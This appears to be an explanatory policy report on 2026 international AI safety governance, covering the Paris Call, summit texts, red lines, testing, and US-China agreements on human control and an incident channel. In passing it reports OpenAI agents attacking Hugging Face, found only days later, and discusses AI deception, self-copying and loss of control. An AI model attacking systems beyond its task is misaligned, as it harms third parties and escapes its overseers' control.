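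- The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a new mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts to evaluate their models and have ways to interrupt a model's operation.
- Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

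The standard formats and the repository are the furthest any group of governments has gone towards making evaluation results comparable. If a Canadian and a Norwegian evaluator report success rates, uncertainty and test conditions in the same way, a Finnish official can compare their results without first contacting both, though she would still have to decide what the results mean for Finland.

The restriction to "non-sensitive" material limits how useful the repository will be. Evaluators can probably publish a finding that a model is nearly useless to a would-be bioterrorist, but they have good reason to withhold one that explains what kind of dangerous help a model gives. The repository could therefore contain mostly reassuring results. The signatories could avoid this by publishing at least that an evaluation took place and whether the model crossed a threshold, but they would need to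 agree on the threshold.

The commitment on interrupting models resembles the Global Call's example about shutdown, but it also has a gap, because Mistral is best known for open-weight models, which the company can't recall once they are released.

The French Center for AI Safety, which helped to organise the Global Call, said that the text lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. Libnanews notes that the Élysée's announcement contained no timetable or penalties. The companies could therefore interpret their promises very narrowly, or take a long time to keep them without missing a deadline. The planned liability rules may matter most, because courts can enforce them once a government has written them into law.

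Macron came closest to calling for an outright ban when he spoke about children. In an interview published the same day, he said that if some uses of AI put children at risk, "then it must be banned", according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026, in French). He expected AI companies to agree, in a separate charter, to let assessors audit and certify their models before children used them. That would be a firmer check than anything the Paris Call requires for biological weapons. At their June meeting, the G7 leaders also wanted harmonised rules among advanced economies to protect children, according to Brookings. Child safety is an easier subject for a red line because nobody campaigns against protecting children, and no country fears that complying will put it at a military disadvantage.

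Macron also said he would pursue European rules and push "the Americans, the Canadians and the others" to do the same. His plan is for other countries to adopt similar rules rather than for Europe to recognise theirs.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, intends to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Her position is compatible with mutual recognition, but she did not propose it.

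### What became of the experts' demands

| Text | Named red lines | Thresholds | Independent assurance | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | None | None | Mostly testing by developers | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Two severe risks, but no ban | A plan to develop them | Evaluation in general terms | None; leaders support "interoperability" separately |
| Seoul companies, 2024 | Each company defines "intolerable" risk | Each company sets its own | Companies explain how outsiders take part, if they do | None |
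| Council of Europe, 2024 | A duty to consider bans | None | National oversight | None |
| Paris, 2025 | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | None | Voluntary initiatives | None |
| Military AI, 2026 | Human responsibility for weapons | None | Testing, with no outside check reported | None; states share some information |
| UN co-chairs' summary, 2026 | Not a main theme | Not a main theme | Not a main theme | Not a main theme |
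| September call, 2026 | General demand for human control | States meet when a model crosses one; no levels set | Companies should accept independent evaluation | None; common standards and access to "trusted evaluation" |
| Paris Call, 2026 | None; developers need a way to interrupt models | None announced | Developers help qualified outside experts | None; standard formats and a public repository |

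Support for independent assurance has grown the most. At Bletchley, governments largely relied on developers to test their own models, but three years later two groups of governments wanted outsiders to do it. Neither group made an independent test a legal condition of release. "Sufficient" access is also open to interpretation, and the restrictions in OpenAI's agreements with its assessors show how a company might interpret it.

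Governments have been less consistent about thresholds. The ministers in Seoul planned to develop them, the leaders in Paris ignored them nine months later, and they returned in September 2026 without any numbers. Meanwhile, the only thresholds in use were set by companies and a few national or regional laws. To share a threshold, governments would have to agree on how to measure a dangerous ability and how much of it to tolerate, which is probably why they put this off.

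No group of governments has adopted any of the five Beijing red lines as a prohibition. The closest wording is in the September call, where the leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This makes no exceptions but is too general to test, since a government could claim oversight even if an engineer approved an AI's work without reading it.

None of the texts commits a state to accept another state's results, so none adopts the mutual recognition that the Venice signatories proposed. This may be partly because most countries don't yet certify frontier models. The common framework and standard formats from Paris would be useful preparation if somebody builds them. Mutual recognition also lacks public backing, since it is much harder to rally people behind comparable test reports than behind a ban on AI-designed plagues.

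### Access and a voice

For many governments, the gap between countries in AI is a more basic concern than how frontier models are tested. The September signatories acknowledged this, writing that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. According to Brookings' summary, the UN panel's report goes further, attributing the divide to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access to finished products. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving around 10% for all other countries.

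To a government in that position, an agreement on frontier safety can look like a set of rules that others wrote for AI systems it doesn't own. It would probably gain from a ban on dangerous systems, since its hospitals are as vulnerable as anyone's. But it might also lose cheap access to a model that its schools or farmers use, and have no say in whether that model is judged too dangerous. Several participants in the Brookings discussion saw the Geneva Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. They would have less influence in a small group like the one Macron assembled, where Sierra Leone was the only African country represented at leaders' level.

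Rich countries could offer help with testing in return for support on safety. The UN already has many programmes for building AI capacity, but they are scattered. Speakers in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript from Geneva, counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87, or 14%, involved more than one body. The initiatives included 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but comparatively little training. Countries need trained evaluators far more than additional tools if they want to judge foreign safety cases.

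A representative of the Inter-American Development Bank told the same meeting that technological sovereignty is "not about doing everything alone". She proposed that Latin America combine national capabilities with regional coordination. With a shared regional evaluator, small states could afford to check foreign results and would have something to offer in a recognition agreement.

### Two deadlines

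The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers hoped that governments would at least start negotiations, but they had not done so by early December. The September call comes closest, but its signatories asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. The Paris signatories agreed only to study a cooperation mechanism. On 1 December, EU ministers were still asking for talks on a global pact to begin.

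The Global Call for AI Red Lines helped make frontier risks a subject for heads of government, or was at least early in a movement that did. It had less effect on what they promised. According to the campaign, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, were among the first to sign. Fourteen months later, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, which contains no list of red lines.

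Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November Guterres asked countries to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, before this new deadline, but his successor can press for the framework at the New York Dialogue in May and during Britain's G20 presidency.

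A framework could take many forms, from a treaty to another declaration. A globally inclusive one would need the United States and China. Both countries signed the New Delhi text, which required almost nothing, but did not join the September call.

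## What the United States and China have agreed

Most of the world's notable AI models come from the United States and China, so a red line that neither accepts would mostly bind countries that don't build frontier models. Every expert statement therefore depends on these two governments, but neither had joined the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI when it launched. AI100, a Stanford University project that assesses AI's effects on society, concluded on 10 November that rules are possible only if the two cooperate, according to Коммерсантъ's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). Its analysts were pessimistic because both countries treat AI as a contest they have to win.

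Even so, the two governments have agreed on a few things since 2024, though none of them is a treaty.

### Nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's summary. Of everything the two countries have agreed, this comes closest to a red line because it makes no exceptions. It limits use rather than capability.

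The word "decision" covers only the last step. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and reports that missiles will land in six minutes, and a president with no time to check orders a counterattack. A human made the decision, but nearly everything he knew came from the system. The two leaders also affirmed a need without promising any particular action, and neither side can inspect the other's command system.

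Both could agree to this fairly cheaply, since a leader who lets software launch nuclear weapons gives up control of his own arsenal.

### A dialogue and a warning channel

The next agreement came under Donald Trump. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the talks covered a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for incidents.

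*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The table adds what each side said after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
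| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans always involved in military decisions | AI in general to remain under human control |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the wording the Americans had adopted, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, and China kept "AI" in its own announcement. The difference in wording is mostly harmless as long as both countries mean the same technology. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so a treaty would need to define the term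 to make clear that it covered today's models.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't specify which AI incidents justify using the communication channel, what information the two sides would share or when the channel would start.

If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face on 11 July had instead broken into a bank in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have seen an attack from an American company's computers and might have suspected American intelligence. A quick message from Washington that a test had gone wrong could have prevented retaliation. But OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so Washington could not have sent that message for the first nine days.

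The US government might not have known on 20 July either. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord doesn't require reports either, and it sets no deadlines. California's law requires them, but they go to a state office and normally aren't due for 15 days.

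The US government would also have trouble checking OpenAI's account. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal body for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among its internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and others. It has no central body for AI safety, so it would first have to decide which agency should answer the call.

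Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government could use the same excuse for a deliberate attack. The message would be more convincing if the attack stopped soon afterwards and the Americans supplied the agents' records. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what those records should contain.

### What came out of Shenzhen

The Korea Times interpreted the exchange due by November as the leaders' own meeting. Neither CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions a separate session of the dialogue in its account of the summit. The known results are statements the participants made afterwards.

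Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He later told reporters that they would create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He didn't specify in either remark anything that an AI system must not do.

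Bessent was more specific about military AI. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first limit is broader. If a drone picks out a lorry and fires on it, the first limit would require a human to take part in the decision, but the second would let the drone act alone, because hardly anyone would call that a major action.

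"Involved" is also weaker than the 2024 wording, "human control". An officer who approves a target every few seconds is involved but has no time to disagree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said that China's military wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports his comments and adds that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement.

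The Chinese account is broader than Bessent's. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account, but the quoted words don't mention the military. The governments will have no common text to consult if they later disagree about a weapon.

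The dialogue may still produce something more useful for mutual recognition. In a speech shortly before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could help Chinese and American testers learn why their results differ, without requiring either government to accept the other's conclusions.

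### The American position

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. The same week, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. These positions are compatible if he objects to a world regulator but not to rules that the two countries agree on and each enforce at home.

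At home, his administration also relies on voluntary accords with companies, but it doesn't want companies to limit the government in return. According to Brookings, a June 2026 presidential memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. A company with a red line against certain military uses could therefore lose its government contracts.

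The administration also regards the American lead in AI as a safety measure. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he had said in May that there would probably be no talks on AI if China were ahead. He also said that America would write its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". Other countries would then harmonise with American rules, whereas under mutual recognition America would also have to accept some Chinese results.

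The United States does make agreements about who gets AI technology. In November it joined eight partners in a pact to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The pact's stated purpose is to guard against a rival state's access or influence, which would not cover a model that escaped its American developer.

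On the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. CNA reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States.

### The Chinese position

Chinese leaders call for common rules more readily than American leaders do. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

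The most detailed Chinese proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to *Special Edition*, its 13 proposals include emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and shared platforms for "mutually recognized AI safety testing". The testing proposal is very close to what the Venice signatories had proposed ten months earlier. The plan would also run global AI governance through the UN, an approach Washington rejects.

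But the plan names no government body to carry it out, and the conference, not the central government, issued it. The plan also leaves open whether China would accept American test results or only wants others to accept Chinese ones. In July 2026 CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their ability to evaluate models. Brookings describes this as a call for shared benchmarks and resources, which would make results easier to compare.

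China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization aims to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow gaps between countries, and coordinate governance. Only the third goal might involve red lines. A chair's statement from the 2026 conference in Shanghai called for stronger cooperation on governance and highlighted open-source development and data security, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Open-source development appeals to countries that can't afford to train their own models, but it also makes several red lines harder to enforce. The 2025 plan partly acknowledges this by proposing safety guidelines for open-source communities.

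Senior Chinese officials discussing loss of control mostly repeat the principle that humanity should always control AI. Premier Li Qiang said this in 2025, and Xi said much the same in Washington and Shenzhen. The detailed warnings come from people close to the government. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, said AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

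Huo Fupeng, an official of the national planning commission, went a little further and praised Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law", which includes yellow and red lines for AI, as a leading example of Chinese thinking on safety. His praise shows that the idea is respectable in official circles, but the government hasn't adopted the laboratory's lines as prohibitions.

### Why rivals might agree on narrow limits

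The main reason for optimism is that the two countries share some dangers. If terrorists released an AI-designed virus in Shanghai, passengers could carry it to Los Angeles the next day. Experts cited by Lim and Kok also see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management because both countries are vulnerable.

Bessent argued that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He is partly right, because a government can compete to build the best model and still refuse to let it start a war. His claim is less true of smaller military decisions, where a side that waits for human approval may react more slowly.

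Arms control offers some encouragement. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they couldn't agree on inspections. Although the three countries still didn't trust each other, each could check most of what the others had promised.

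The recent trade truce works in a similar way. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China imposed broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics. Both governments then suspended these measures. If either brings them back, exporters will notice quickly and the other government can retaliate.

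### Why they might not

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the less encouraging precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Most of the proposed limits on frontier AI would have the same weakness today, because neither the United States nor China can see what the other trains in a closed data centre.

Such a promise is more likely to hold when cheating would gain little or would probably be discovered. Suppose a government gains 20 units by cheating and loses 50 if its rival finds out. On these figures alone, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is above 40% (20/50). If the government gains only 1 unit, any chance above 2% is enough to deter it. These invented numbers illustrate why a promise not to build the best hacking model needs more checking than a promise about nuclear launch, which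 can hold with hardly any.

Each side also suspects the other's reasons for talking. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, Al Bayan reports, he said that China wanted to stop American progress because China was so far behind. In July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators had said that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. People who believe either claim will see any proposed limit as an attempt to slow their own side down.

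If Bessent is serious about his condition that America must be ahead, Chinese officials can expect the talks to end once China catches up, so they have little reason to accept limits that would preserve America's lead.

Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made further safety talks less likely. Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to, she said. Trump lost both chambers of Congress in November. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations with China to become more hostile once the new Congress meets in January, but some Democrats want much stricter rules for AI companies. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a ban on superintelligence.

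### The red lines each argument favours

The best argument for limiting what criminals and terrorists do with AI is that they endanger both the United States and China. Neither government has to give up a weapon of its own, and each can enforce the limit at home. Open-weight models are the hard part, because China would have to stop its companies from publishing some of them. But a breach would be easy to find. An American laboratory could download a Chinese model, without asking to visit a data centre, and test whether it helps with biological weapons. Chinese testers could do the same with an American model.

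The arms-control precedents support limits whose breach outsiders can see, such as a ban on publishing models above an agreed level of biological capability. They are much less helpful for limits on how armies use AI. The nuclear statement is an exception because cheating would bring little benefit. A general rule on autonomous weapons would need more than good faith, because weapons that act faster without human approval may win battles, and outsiders can't tell from the wreckage whether a human approved the shot.

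Loss of control falls in between. Neither government wants a system that its own developers can't stop, so both would benefit from sharing ways to detect deception or contain agents, and they could do this without agreeing on a prohibition. A ban on systems that can copy themselves would be harder to agree on, because complying might slow development and neither side could check the other's unpublished models.

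The objections about secrecy and commercial stakes apply most strongly to limits on self-improvement and autonomous cyberattack. These abilities could help one country stay ahead of the other, and a developer can use them for months without publishing anything. The two governments are unlikely to ban them until they can inspect each other's data centres.
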